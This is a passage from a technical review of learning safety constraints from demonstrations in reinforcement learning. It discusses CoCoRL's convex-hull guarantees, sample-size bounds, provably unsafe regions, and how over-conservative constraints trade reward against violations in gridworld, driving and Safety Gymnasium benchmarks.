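"Safe" here means staying within set limits, which is a weaker condition than being harmless. In the driving experiment, a policy counts as safe if it collides on no more than 5% of steps, leaves the road on no more than 10%, and speeds or drives too close to other cars on no more than 20% of steps for each. The theorem guarantees that the agent will stay within the limits the demonstrators kept to, however loose those are.

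The learner must also estimate each demonstrator's feature expectations from recordings. Theorem 5 gives the number of recordings it needs. With $m$ costs, $k$ demonstrated policies and $d$ features, the policies in the estimated hull exceed their limits by at most $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learner has

$$n > \frac{d \,\log(mk/\delta)}{2\eta^2(1-\gamma)}$$

recordings of each policy. Take four features, four costs, 200 policies, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With this $\gamma$, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 10, so $\eta = 0.5$ corresponds to five percentage points. The formula gives 775 recordings per policy.

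That figure is probably too low, because the proof appears to drop a square. It relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which uses the square of the amount by which one recording can shift the estimate, and the proof uses the amount itself. If we restore the square, and use the fact that each cost lies between 0 and 1 per step, the requirement becomes

$$n > \frac{\log(mk/\delta)}{2\eta^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

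or 1,937 recordings per policy. Even then, an error of five percentage points could double the permitted rate of collisions from 5% to 10%. Cutting the error to one point takes 25 times as many recordings, about 48,400 from each of 200 drivers.

No human demonstrator will supply that many, or follow exactly the same policy throughout. Lindner and colleagues accept that a designer with few recordings per policy needs a further assumption, such as that each individual recorded trip was safe. They also describe a stricter hull, which keeps only the points that belong to the hull for every plausible value of the estimates. It restores exact safety with high probability, but it can be empty when data are scarce.

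### Passing an obstacle on either side

Suppose two drivers meet an obstacle in the middle of a road. One passes two metres to its left and the other two metres to its right. The only feature is the car's average sideways position as it passes.

| Policy | Average position | Runs that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Always pass on the left | −2 m | none |
| Always pass on the right | +2 m | none |
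| Toss a coin before setting off | 0 m | none |
| Drive through the middle | 0 m | all |

The hull contains every average from −2 to +2, so the inferred safe set includes the last policy, which always crashes. The premise that mixtures of safe policies are safe still holds, because the real mixture is the coin toss, which never hits anything. The premise about features fails. The cost of a collision is zero on both sides and high in the middle, and no weighted sum of sideways position has that shape, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. If the designer adds a feature for time spent within a metre of the obstacle, both drivers and every mixture of them score zero on it. Driving through the middle scores more than zero, so it falls outside the hull.

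Obstacles leave holes in the set of safe *positions*, which makes the set non-convex, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) points out. They can also split the safe choices into separate regions, as *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) describes for driving and robotics. Neither fact is a reason not to mix policies, because a mixture doesn't have to put the car anywhere between the two routes.

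Mixing can also fail when several agents run the same policy. Suppose a company installs one policy in a whole fleet of delivery robots, which meet head-on in corridors. If every robot keeps to its right, or every robot keeps to its left, none of them collide. If each robot picks a side by tossing a coin, half of the meetings end in a collision. A CMDP treats the rest of the world as fixed, but here the other robots' behavior changes along with the policy.

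In a small environment, a designer can fully satisfy the premise about features by giving each state-action pair a feature that counts how often the policy takes that action in that state. Every possible cost function on states and actions is a weighted sum of those counts. However, this makes the hull much tighter, so it allows only mixtures of what the demonstrators did in each state. With fewer features, the hull allows more, but the designer can more easily leave out a danger.

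### Replaying the demonstrators

Kim and colleagues, who prefer to restrict the set of candidate constraints, object that CoCoRL forces the learner to replay what the experts have done. They argue that such a learner can't generalise meaningfully and might do extremely badly on a new task.

CoCoRL's convergence theorem is a partial reply. It concerns *policy regret*, the reward that the agent loses by staying in the inferred safe set when the true one is larger:

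$$\text{policy regret} = G_r(\pi_{\text{true}}) - G_r(\pi_{\text{inferred}}),$$

where $G_r$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the best policy in the true safe set, and $\pi_{\text{inferred}}$ is the best one in the inferred safe set. Lindner and colleagues assume that rewards, like costs, are weighted sums of the features. They also assume that each demonstrator follows the best safe policy for their own reward, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks. The true safe set then has flat faces and a finite number $N$ of corners, and every reward has a best policy at one of the corners. Each demonstration typically reveals a corner. As demonstrations accumulate, the corners that matter for the tasks turn up, and expected regret falls to zero. The probability of any regret on a new task is at most $\delta$ after

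$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}$$

demonstrations. For ten corners and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 459. The number of corners can grow steeply with the number of features.

Lindner and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrators who only tend towards better policies, but the bound is far too large to be useful. With ten corners, four features, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about $10^{18}$ demonstrations. An agent may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that.

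Much of Kim and colleagues' argument also holds under these assumptions. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the best policy in the hull is always at one of its corners, and the corners are demonstrated policies. The agent has no regret because someone has already demonstrated the best policy.

The gridworld experiments support this. Lindner and colleagues used 10×10 grids with 20 goal cells, 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them, and four constraints. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The features were the counts for each state and action. They compared CoCoRL with an idealised imitator, which keeps the demonstrated policies and picks whichever is best for the new reward, and with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which learn a reward or a penalty.

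The other experiment used a driving simulator, highway-env, in which a car approaches a four-way intersection and turns left, turns right or goes straight. Its demonstrations were synthetic, and each result was averaged over five random seeds. Both experiments tested the learned constraints on the original tasks, on new tasks and in a changed environment.

| Test | CoCoRL | Idealised imitator | Inverse reinforcement learning |
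|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same distribution of goals | Safe, approaches the best safe return | Same as CoCoRL | Unsafe |
| Grid, new set of goals | Safe | Same as CoCoRL | Unsafe |
| Grid, learned with 20% random moves, tested with none | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Intersection, same tasks | Safe | Higher return than CoCoRL | Often unsafe |
| Intersection, learned from turns, tested on going straight | Safe, good return | Much lower return | Unsafe more often than on the same tasks |
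| Intersection, learned among defensive drivers, tested among aggressive ones | Safe | Unsafe | Often unsafe |

In the first two grid tests, CoCoRL gained nothing over choosing among the demonstrated policies. It had an advantage over the imitator in the changed environments because the imitator copies actions, whose consequences may differ there. CoCoRL searches for a new policy with acceptable totals in the new environment. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't depend on how the environment moves from state to state, so the guarantee carries over if the features, costs and limits stay the same. The guarantee doesn't ensure that an acceptable policy exists there.

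At the intersection, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high return. With fewer, the hull was small, and the solver sometimes found no policy inside it. A default controller then kept the car stopped before the intersection, which earned nothing. Lindner and colleagues attribute these failures to the solver, which relies on random search to find its first allowed policy, so the hull may still have contained a better policy. Every policy the solver found in the hull was truly safe.

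The car that learned only from turns and still drove straight is the best answer to the charge that CoCoRL only replays demonstrations. The hull restricts feature totals, so it can allow a manoeuvre that nobody demonstrated if the totals fall inside it. But this success depended on the choice of features. The simulator recorded nine, including whether the car turned left, turned right or went straight. For simplicity, Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four (speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road). They note that the method also works with all nine, but needs more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to learn that the other features are harmless. If the hull had included the feature for going straight, every demonstrated turn and every mixture of turns would have scored zero on it, and CoCoRL would have forbidden the car to go straight. Leaving that feature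 out built in the assumption that going straight was not dangerous in itself.

The experiments show that the method works when the premises hold. They don't test the premises, because the simulated demonstrators were built to obey the limits and the four features were exactly the ones the limits concerned.

### A fallback that does no harm

A fallback has to be harmless from every state in which the agent might need it. Standing still is a good fallback before an intersection but not on a level crossing. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates states that satisfy the constraints now from those that will keep satisfying them under the agent's policy. A car halfway through a bend at high speed may be breaking no rule, but braking hard could still put it in the ditch.

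Without a fallback, the forbid-by-default rule can be impossible to follow. If a car skids into a position that no demonstrator was ever in, no demonstration supports braking, steering or doing nothing. The rule then forbids all three, even though the car must do one of them.

The demonstrations may not support the fallback either, because the rule, taken literally, forbids driving more carefully than everyone who was recorded. A hull has a boundary on every side, including the low-hazard side. Ann and Ben each speed or tailgate on 12% of steps in total, and so does every mixture of them. A driver who speeds on 1% of steps and tailgates on 1% is therefore outside their hull, and so is a parked car.

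In the intersection experiment, Lindner and colleagues supplied the stationary controller themselves, which was justified because they knew that waiting there was safe. But a designer who relies on such knowledge for the fallback can also use it elsewhere. If speeding and tailgating can only add to the costs, any driver who does less of both than some mixture of Ann and Ben must be within the limits, so this assumption adds the careful driver to the safe set.

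### What lies outside the safe set

Corollary 1 supports the premise that nothing outside the hull is guaranteed safe. The hull's faces form a list of costs and limits, and the world's real constraints might be exactly that list. In that case, every policy outside the hull is unsafe and all the demonstrations are safe. Each demonstrator is also behaving optimally under suitable rewards, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. The demonstrations would look the same as they do now, so they can't rule this case out, and no larger set is guaranteed safe without additional assumptions.

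Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reach a similar result for places on a map, and they also identify what is provably *unsafe*. They assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal and that the learner knows what the demonstrator was minimising, such as distance. Their method divides the map into cells and writes $o_z = 1$ if cell $z$ is unsafe and $o_z = 0$ if it is safe. Every demonstrated path must have

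$$\sum_{z \in \text{path}} o_z = 0,$$

and every possible path that would have been cheaper must have

$$\sum_{z \in \text{path}} o_z \ge 1,$$

because the demonstrator would otherwise have taken it. To test a cell, the method marks it safe and looks for a way to fill in the rest of the map. If there is none, the cell is provably unsafe. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots from instructions in ordinary language, still uses the inference from cheaper paths.

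This produces three regions. Cells on demonstrated paths are provably safe, some of the others are provably unsafe, and the rest are undetermined. On the nine-cell grid, the top row is safe, M is unsafe and the bottom row is undetermined, as before. No cell off the demonstrated paths can be proved safe under these rules, because marking another such cell unsafe never breaks either condition.

Chou and colleagues worked through an example on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. The table gives the number that remain after demonstrations.

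| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the demonstrated paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using the cheaper paths as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

Since 256 is $2^8$, the four demonstrations left eight cells unvisited. The last three possibilities differ only on two cells, so the other six are provably unsafe. Every lower-cost path that crosses one of the two uncertain cells also crosses another possibly unsafe cell, so no further demonstration can distinguish between the remaining possibilities. At least one of the two cells must be unsafe, so forbidding both rules out at most one safe cell, and the forbid-by-default rule is only slightly over-conservative here.

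The undetermined region is usually much larger. Chou and colleagues prove that, for an agent moving in steps, only the outer shell of a forbidden area, one step deep, is provably unsafe. The interior is also dangerous but stays undetermined, so the forbid-by-default rule is right to exclude it. Less skilled demonstrators also leave more undetermined. If a demonstrator's path may cost up to 10% more than the best one, the learner can be sure that another path is forbidden only if it costs less than $1/1.1$, or about 91%, of the demonstrated path's cost.

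Lindner and colleagues sort whole policies into the same three groups. Suppose the only feature is average speed, and two demonstrators average 50 and 70 km/h. If each chose the best allowed speed for a reward that rises or falls steadily with speed, then the faster one wanted to go faster, and anything above 70 is unsafe. By the same reasoning, anything below 50 is unsafe, and nothing is undetermined. Without the assumption that the demonstrators chose optimally, every speed outside the range from 50 to 70 is undetermined.

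A designer can also shrink the undetermined region by assuming a shape for the constraint. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) computes guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe sets for constraints of an assumed form, such as a box. In one dimension, a box is an interval, so if the forbidden interval contains the point 5 and a demonstrator has stood at 7, everything beyond 7 is safe, even though nobody has been there.

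### From "no guarantee" to "forbidden"

Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy they can't show to be unsafe, there is a possible world in which that policy is safe and the demonstrators behave exactly as they did. An undetermined policy therefore can't be guaranteed safe or shown to be unsafe. The lack of a guarantee doesn't imply that the agent should refrain, just as the lack of proof that the policy is unsafe doesn't imply that the agent should go ahead.

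To get to "forbidden", we need a judgement about harms and benefits. Suppose an undetermined action is unsafe with probability $p$. If it is safe it brings a benefit $B$, and if it is unsafe it does harm $H$. The fallback costs $W$, perhaps because waiting has a price. Comparing expected values, the agent should take the fallback if

$$p > \frac{B + W}{B + H}.$$

The errand from S to B3 on the nine-cell grid requires crossing undetermined cells. If arriving is worth 1, a lion would do 999 worth of harm, and waiting does no harm, the robot should stay put whenever the danger is more likely than 0.1%. If the worst outcome is a scratched table leg, with a harm of 3, it should go unless the danger is more likely than 25%. If the danger is a lion but the robot is carrying urgent medicine, so that waiting does 99 worth of harm, the threshold is 10%. The demonstrations and the undetermined cells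 are the same in all three cases.

A designer might refuse to weigh harms against benefits and allow only actions that come with a guarantee. That position is hard to hold consistently, because it rules out any fallback that nobody demonstrated, and the guarantees themselves permit some collisions and hold only with a chosen probability.

Forbidding everything not shown can also leave the agent unable to do its task. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) calls planning only guaranteed-safe movements "impossible in most realistic scenarios". Its example is a robot arm in a cluttered home, where the demonstrations would have to come right up against each of the many constraints before any new movement was certain to be safe. The guaranteed-safe region can be tiny, or in separate pieces with no safe path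 between them. The paper's planner instead accepts a chosen probability of breaking a constraint. The designer has to decide whether that should be 1% or 10%, based on how bad a violation would be and how much the task matters.

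## Whether stricter constraints buy safety, and what performance they cost

People who defend over-conservative constraints expect the agent to give up some reward and break the true rules less often in return, just as a designer who accepts a 1% chance of a violation instead of 10% expects lower performance. If everything the learned constraint allows is safe, an agent that obeys it is safe too. But training doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys, and in experiments some agents have lost nearly all their reward while still breaking the true rules.

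### How a stricter constraint can make an agent less safe

Training usually enforces a constraint through a rising penalty on the learned cost. Liu and colleagues note that, in principle, the best penalised policy does as well as the best constrained one. In practice, this requires that some policy satisfy the constraint and that training run long enough to find it.

A stricter constraint can go wrong in the nine-cell grid, where the agent must get from S to B3 and only M is truly dangerous. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for arriving, loses 1 for each move, and scores 0 for staying put. If the constraint forbids only M, the agent takes the bottom row at any positive penalty, since that route is as short as the one through M. Now suppose a stricter constraint also forbids the bottom row, including B3. The agent incurs the penalty for every forbidden cell it enters.

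| Route | Moves | Forbidden cells | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through M and G | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Along the top, then G | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Along the bottom | 3 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −11 |
| Stay at S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training stops when the penalty is 1, the agent goes straight through M, which it would never have done under the looser constraint. At a penalty of 3 it takes the top route, and at 6 it stays where it is. The strict constraint keeps the agent out of danger only if training continues until the penalty is high enough.

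Staying at S satisfied the constraint, but some learned constraints are infeasible, meaning no policy satisfies them. Anwar and colleagues' network gives every step a positive cost, so they set a small positive limit. When Papadopoulos and Vouros re-ran the method, their settings listed a limit of exactly zero. Rounding aside, no policy can meet that limit, so the penalty keeps growing, as it did in Peng and Billard's HalfCheetah experiment.

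As the penalty weight grows, small differences in learned cost eventually outweigh large differences in reward. Suppose two policies are both harmless, but one has a reward of 10 and a learned cost of 0.04, while the other has a reward of 2 and a learned cost of 0.03. With a penalty weight of 100, they score 6 and −1, so the agent picks the first. With a weight of 1,000, they score −30 and −28, so the agent picks the second and loses 8 points of reward without becoming any safer. The 0.01 difference in cost that caused the switch may be noise in the network.

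Optimisers can fail to meet a cost limit even when they are given the true costs. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach goals and press buttons, with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Two established algorithms, PCPO and IPO, earned better returns than the paper's own method but failed to find a policy within the limit. These tests used no inferred constraints, so over-conservatism can't explain the failure.

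### One unfamiliar step

When a method multiplies per-step safety scores, a low score on one unfamiliar step is enough to mark the whole run as unsafe. A long run can also get a low score without any unfamiliar steps. If each of 1,000 steps scores 0.99, the product is about 0.00004.

Multiplying the scores also gives the agent little reason to return to safety. If the agent takes one step with a score of 0.05 and then goes back to familiar states that score close to 1, the cost of the run is about 0.95. If it instead takes ten more steps with scores of 0.05, the cost is almost exactly 1, so going back lowers the cost by only 0.05. If the cost of each step were added instead, going back would lower the total by about 9.5. Papadopoulos and Vouros object that judging whole trajectories leaves the agent unable to recover safety at any later step.

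Their own method, SafeQIL (Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning), judges single states instead. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones, and the agent receives roughly

$$R = \phi(s)\, r(s,a) + (1-\phi(s)) \log \phi(s).$$

In a familiar state, the agent earns the ordinary reward. In an unfamiliar state with $\phi = 0.05$ and a task reward of 1, it gets about −2.8, but it earns normally again as soon as it returns to familiar states. To keep the agent from expecting high rewards in states that were never demonstrated, SafeQIL also finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalises any estimate of future reward that exceeds the estimate for that state.

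Papadopoulos and Vouros warn that this classifier can still err in either direction far from the demonstrations. A learned constraint can too, even a very simple one. Zhang and colleagues tested ICSDICE on two robots that had to stay at or above −3 on a track, and the method had to learn only that number. It set the limit at −1.23 for HalfCheetah, which is too strict, and at −3.99 for the ant, which is too loose, so a designer could not have relied on it to err on the side of caution.

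### When stopping is the dangerous action

Standing still was a safe fallback in Lindner and colleagues' intersection task, but it can cause a crash on a highway. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a driving task built from recordings of German highways, in which the agent must reach its destination without colliding, leaving the road or running out of time. In one version, the constraint is a speed limit of 40 m/s.

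A car that stops in its lane obeys that limit. But a driver behind it who is doing 30 m/s, takes one second to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 86 metres to stop. If the stopped car comes into view closer than that, the driver has to swerve or hit it, and the agent's violation rate for speed would still be zero. The benchmark reports collisions and time-outs separately, so readers can notice this kind of failure.

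### Four tasks with human demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with other methods on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. In PointCircle, it earns reward for circling but must stay inside a boundary. A car-like robot must press buttons in CarButton and push an object to a goal in CarPush. A person recorded 40 demonstrations of each task by driving the robots with a keyboard, all with a cost of zero. They trained every method with three random seeds, then ran 40 test episodes.

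They compared SafeQIL with two methods that infer constraints. ICRL is Anwar and colleagues' method, which they ran with two groups of settings, numbered 2 and 7. VICRL, or variational ICRL, comes from the benchmark paper and learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single one. SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrator. SAC and PPO are ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms with no constraint. These are the average rewards, with standard deviations across seeds for the trained agents:

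| Method | PointGoal | PointCircle | CarButton | CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4 ± 1.6 | 24.3 ± 4.0 | 14.1 ± 5.7 | 7.5 ± 1.8 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 27.1 ± 4.1 | −3.8 ± 3.1 | −0.6 ± 0.7 |
| VICRL | 21.9 ± 1.2 | 26.3 ± 0.7 | −14.1 ± 10.8 | −9.1 ± 8.6 |
| ICRL, settings 2 | 23.2 ± 1.3 | 28.4 ± 17.4 | 0.3 ± 2.2 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| ICRL, settings 7 | −0.5 ± 4.9 | 8.2 ± 17.1 | −15.8 ± 13.0 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
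| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 9.6 | 0.1 ± 4.7 | 0.8 ± 0.9 |
| SAC | 27.5 ± 0.2 | 58.8 ± 0.7 | 19.5 ± 3.5 | 1.5 ± 0.0 |
| PPO, settings 2 | 23.6 ± 1.6 | 43.2 ± 12.0 | 11.7 ± 1.9 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| PPO, settings 7 | 26.7 ± 0.1 | 32.6 ± 1.3 | 11.7 ± 1.2 | 0.7 ± 0.6 |

And these are the costs, where lower is safer:

| Method | PointGoal | PointCircle | CarButton | CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
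| SafeQIL | 34.2 ± 2.7 | 29.3 ± 8.4 | 70.1 ± 73.0 | 57.2 ± 30.0 |
| VICRL | 63.0 ± 10.8 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 34.7 ± 23.4 | 55.8 ± 71.5 |
| ICRL, settings 2 | 62.6 ± 9.9 | 177.9 ± 6.7 | 222.0 ± 173.6 | 203.1 ± 37.2 |
| ICRL, settings 7 | 42.8 ± 35.4 | 34.1 ± 16.7 | 145.9 ± 23.5 | 178.8 ± 60.7 |
| SAC-GAIL | 44.8 ± 18.6 | 34.0 ± 28.0 | 98.2 ± 81.5 | 88.0 ± 10.6 |
| SAC | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 392.2 ± 4.4 | 299.3 ± 20.6 | 245.4 ± 28.5 |
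| PPO, settings 2 | 61.0 ± 8.0 | 250.4 ± 217.8 | 460.5 ± 6.6 | 316.5 ± 52.8 |
| PPO, settings 7 | 57.2 ± 1.7 | 408.7 ± 2.8 | 431.8 ± 40.2 | 238.6 ± 23.3 |

The trade-off between reward and safety was most favorable in PointCircle. VICRL trains its policies with PPO, so PPO with the same settings shows what the agent would have done without a constraint. VICRL earned 19% less reward than PPO and incurred nearly 99% less cost. It also earned about as much reward as the human. The constraint here is just a boundary, which is probably much easier to learn from 40 demonstrations than how to avoid several obstacles.

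On PointGoal, inferring a constraint with VICRL did not improve safety. Compared with PPO alone, reward fell from 26.7 to 21.9 and cost rose from 57.2 to 63.0. ICRL with settings 2 was almost identical to PPO with those settings. Overall, the inferred constraints made no clear difference compared with PPO. Papadopoulos and Vouros say that both methods did worse than no constraint, but they are comparing PPO-based methods with SAC. ICRL with settings 7 had a lower average cost, but it varied too much between seeds for the gain to be reliable, and the agent earned no reward.

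On CarButton, VICRL cut the cost from 431.8 to 34.7 and its reward fell to −14.1, but it's hard to call that caution. Safety Gymnasium rewards a robot for moving towards its goal, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that the total can turn negative if the robot moves significantly away. A robot that never moved would score about zero. VICRL's robot scored lower than that, and perhaps its cost was low partly because it had driven away from the hazards. The human earned a reward of 14.1 with zero cost, so the task did not require trading reward for safety.

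On CarPush, VICRL and SafeQIL had almost the same average cost, and both had negative rewards. VICRL's cost varied widely across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 71.5 on an average of 55.8. On CarButton, the average costs of SafeQIL and VICRL differed by 35, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 44, so the data don't show which was safer.

Papadopoulos and Vouros were also testing their own method. They tuned the baselines seriously, trying three groups of settings for ICRL and nine for VICRL, but they chose between the groups using PointGoal alone. They then tuned one more setting per task for every constraint-learning method, including SafeQIL. They tuned it to balance reward against true cost, which a designer who doesn't know the constraint could not measure.

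The ranking divides each method's percentage fall in cost by its percentage fall in reward, both relative to SAC. SafeQIL ranks first on PointGoal, with 0.38. But a high ratio is weak evidence of a good trade-off, because a robot that stood still would lose 100% of the reward and, if it incurred no cost, would score 1.0, higher than every method on PointGoal and CarButton. Standing still might incur some cost on CarButton, if a moving object can run into the robot.

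### Making one method stricter

The study's appendix has better evidence about strictness. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two tasks with up to 320 demonstrations, and most methods performed worse. They suggest that the person's driving changed over several days of recording and so gave the methods conflicting examples.

Another possible explanation for VICRL's results is the weight on a training term that favours fewer prohibitions. A lower weight allows a stricter constraint, and Papadopoulos and Vouros chose a new weight each time they changed the number of demonstrations. The results look much more orderly when sorted by weight.

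| Weight | PointGoal demonstrations | Reward | Cost | CarPush demonstrations | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.4 | 33.0 ± 13.7 | 40 | −9.1 | 55.8 ± 71.5 |
| 0.2 | 320 | 12.8 | 54.8 ± 29.3 | 320 | −7.2 | 97.1 ± 59.0 |
| 0.4 | | | | 160 | 0.4 | 145.7 ± 90.0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 21.9 | 63.0 ± 10.8 | 80 | −0.6 | 195.6 ± 54.0 |
| 0.7 | 160 | 21.1 | 62.9 ± 14.3 | | | |

On both tasks, the average cost falls as the weight falls, apart from a negligible difference between 0.6 and 0.7 on PointGoal. This suggests that stricter constraints reduce violations on average, but the number of demonstrations also changes and the results vary a lot between seeds, so it isn't a controlled test. On PointGoal, the strictest version halved the cost but lost almost all the reward, while the person who recorded those demonstrations earned 11.4 with zero cost.

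Caution doesn't always reduce reward. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states on PointGoal, the cost rose from 34.2 to 45.0 and the reward fell from 5.3 to 1.1. When they removed the term that trains the agent on the demonstrations, the cost dropped to 8.4, but the reward dropped to −3.7. The agent needed the demonstrations to learn what to do as well as what to avoid.

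### Earlier and later comparisons

The benchmark paper had already found that a stricter constraint does not always prevent violations in practice. It compared four methods on five simulated robot tasks and two highway tasks, with demonstrations from agents that trained under the true constraints. One method, GACL, is very strict in principle because it adds the logarithm of the network's safety score to the reward, so a step with a score near zero brings an extremely large penalty. GACL had no violations on three of the robot tasks, but it broke the constraint in 42% of runs with a swimming robot and in every run with a pendulum.

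On the highway, GACL had the lowest violation rates, 14% for speed and 19% for distance, but its rewards were −19.3 and −17.0, far below VICRL's −0.9 and 4.6. VICRL's violation rates were 24% and 31%. Imposing the speed and distance constraints together significantly lowered the methods' rewards and left their violation rates about the same. But in another test, moderate random noise in a robot's movements led two methods to learn stricter constraints, and violation rates fell.

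The benchmark's reward figures count only what an agent earns before it first breaks a constraint, so an agent that breaks one early scores badly however well it does afterwards. This makes safety and reward seem more closely linked than they are. VICRL, the benchmark team's own method, earned the most on HalfCheetah with no violations, but part of its lead over methods with violation rates of 40% or more comes from this way of counting.

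Zhang and colleagues' comparison from October 2026 is no more independent, since they too were testing their own method, but it adds some useful evidence about optimisation that an agent can lose nearly all its reward and also be less safe. With the ant that had to stay above −3, IQ-Learn, which imitates the expert without learning an explicit constraint, earned a return of only 258, against 2,449 for Zhang and colleagues' method. It also violated the constraint on 145 steps in 1,000, against 15.

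### Which losses come from conservatism

An agent's shortfall has two parts, the policy regret and a loss from poor optimisation:

$$G_r(\pi_{\text{true}}) - G_r(\pi_{\text{agent}}) = \underbrace{G_r(\pi_{\text{true}}) - G_r(\pi_{\text{inferred}})}_{\text{policy regret}} + \underbrace{G_r(\pi_{\text{inferred}}) - G_r(\pi_{\text{agent}})}_{\text{optimisation loss}}.$$

Again, $\pi_{\text{true}}$ and $\pi_{\text{inferred}}$ are the best policies in the true and inferred safe sets. On the demonstrated task, a constraint that allows the demonstrations also allows the demonstrator's policy, so $\pi_{\text{inferred}}$ earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator did. If an agent earns less than the demonstrator, conservatism can't explain that gap.

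By this test, most of the large losses in the SafeQIL study don't come from over-conservatism. VICRL earned 28 points less than the human on CarButton, but a constraint that forbade everything except what the human did would still have allowed the human's full reward. On CarPush, even SAC earned only 1.5, compared with the human's 7.5. SAC had no constraint, so over-conservatism can't explain that gap, and the agent simply failed to learn the task.

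Conservatism could reduce reward more on PointGoal. SAC earned 27.5 by ignoring the hazards, while the human drove around them and earned 11.4. The best safe policy might earn more than the human, and an agent confined to the human's behaviour would forgo the difference. If SAC's reward is close to the highest possible, that difference is at most about 16 points. SafeQIL earned 6 points less than the human, and conservatism again can't explain that shortfall.

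This test assumes that the network classifies the demonstrated behaviour as allowed. If the hazards are in new places, good driving may differ from the training data, and the constraint may forbid it. The agent then loses reward because the constraint was learned badly, even if the optimiser works well. Rewards and costs alone don't distinguish this problem from poor optimisation. A designer could tell the two apart by training the same agent under the true constraint and comparing the results.

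Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in four simulated mazes. They ran the same reliable route planner with each learned constraint and with the true constraint. They adapted SMODICE, an imitation method, to produce a constraint. The table gives the return and the percentage of steps in violation.

| Maze | True constraint | Zhang and colleagues | ICSDICE | SMODICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2, 1.8% | −55.6, 4.2% | −45.8, 17.4% | −47.1, 17.5% |
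| Wide | −70.2, 3.2% | −68.5, 8.5% | −63.4, 20.0% | −58.2, 22.6% |
| Disk | −48.5, 0% | −48.3, 8.0% | −47.1, 14.0% | −46.4, 18.1% |
| Zigzag | −68.3, 6.0% | −62.4, 9.3% | −56.4, 20.9% | −45.6, 23.0% |

With a good planner, returns rise with violations in every maze, as expected, apart from a near-tie between ICSDICE and SMODICE in the first. This happens because the planner saves time by cutting through forbidden space. Even with the true constraint, some violations remain in three of the mazes because the controller clips corners when following the planned route. None of the learned constraints reduced average reward more than the true one did, so over-conservatism caused no visible loss here. IQ-Learn, which chose its own actions without the planner, had the lowest return in every maze. In the Zigzag maze, it reached the goal from only 7 of 20 starts and still spent 8.6% of its steps in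 violation.

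## Using the inferred constraint on new tasks and in changed environments

On a task that someone has demonstrated, an over-conservative constraint does limited damage because it leaves the demonstrator's route open. But designers want to reuse constraints elsewhere. They may keep the environment and change the reward, for example by sending a robot to a different room. The agent may then need to visit places that no demonstrator had a reason to visit, and the constraint may forbid them needlessly. Or designers may keep the reward and change the dynamics (how actions lead to new states), for example by fitting weaker brakes. This changes which states are dangerous, so a constraint that was exactly right can become too strict or too lax.

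### A new reward in the same environment

Suppose that only M is dangerous on the nine-cell grid, but the constraint forbids every cell off the recorded path. As before, the agent gains 10 points for arriving and loses 1 per move. Policy regret is zero on the trip from S to G, so no test on that trip would reveal the losses on the following two errands. On the errand to B3, the best safe route scores 7, but the constraint allows no route, so the regret is 7. On the errand to B1, which is next to S, the regret is 9.

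One recording of a person walking from S to B3 along the bottom row would prevent both losses, because it shows that B1, B2 and B3 are allowed. Kim and colleagues build their multi-task method on this. They extend the game between a policy player and a constraint player so that each task has its own policy player, and all the tasks share one constraint player:

1. The designer collects demonstrations of several tasks. Each task has its own known reward, but the dynamics and the true constraint are the same throughout.
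2. The learner discards every candidate constraint that would put any of the experts over the limit.
3. Each policy player trains a policy that maximises its own task's reward under the current constraint.
4. The constraint player looks for the constraint $c$ that makes $\sum_k [J(\pi^k,c) - J(\pi_E^k,c)]$ as large as possible. Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of a policy, $\pi^k$ is the learner's policy for task $k$, and $\pi_E^k$ is the expert's. The sum also includes earlier rounds, and an extra term discourages abrupt changes.
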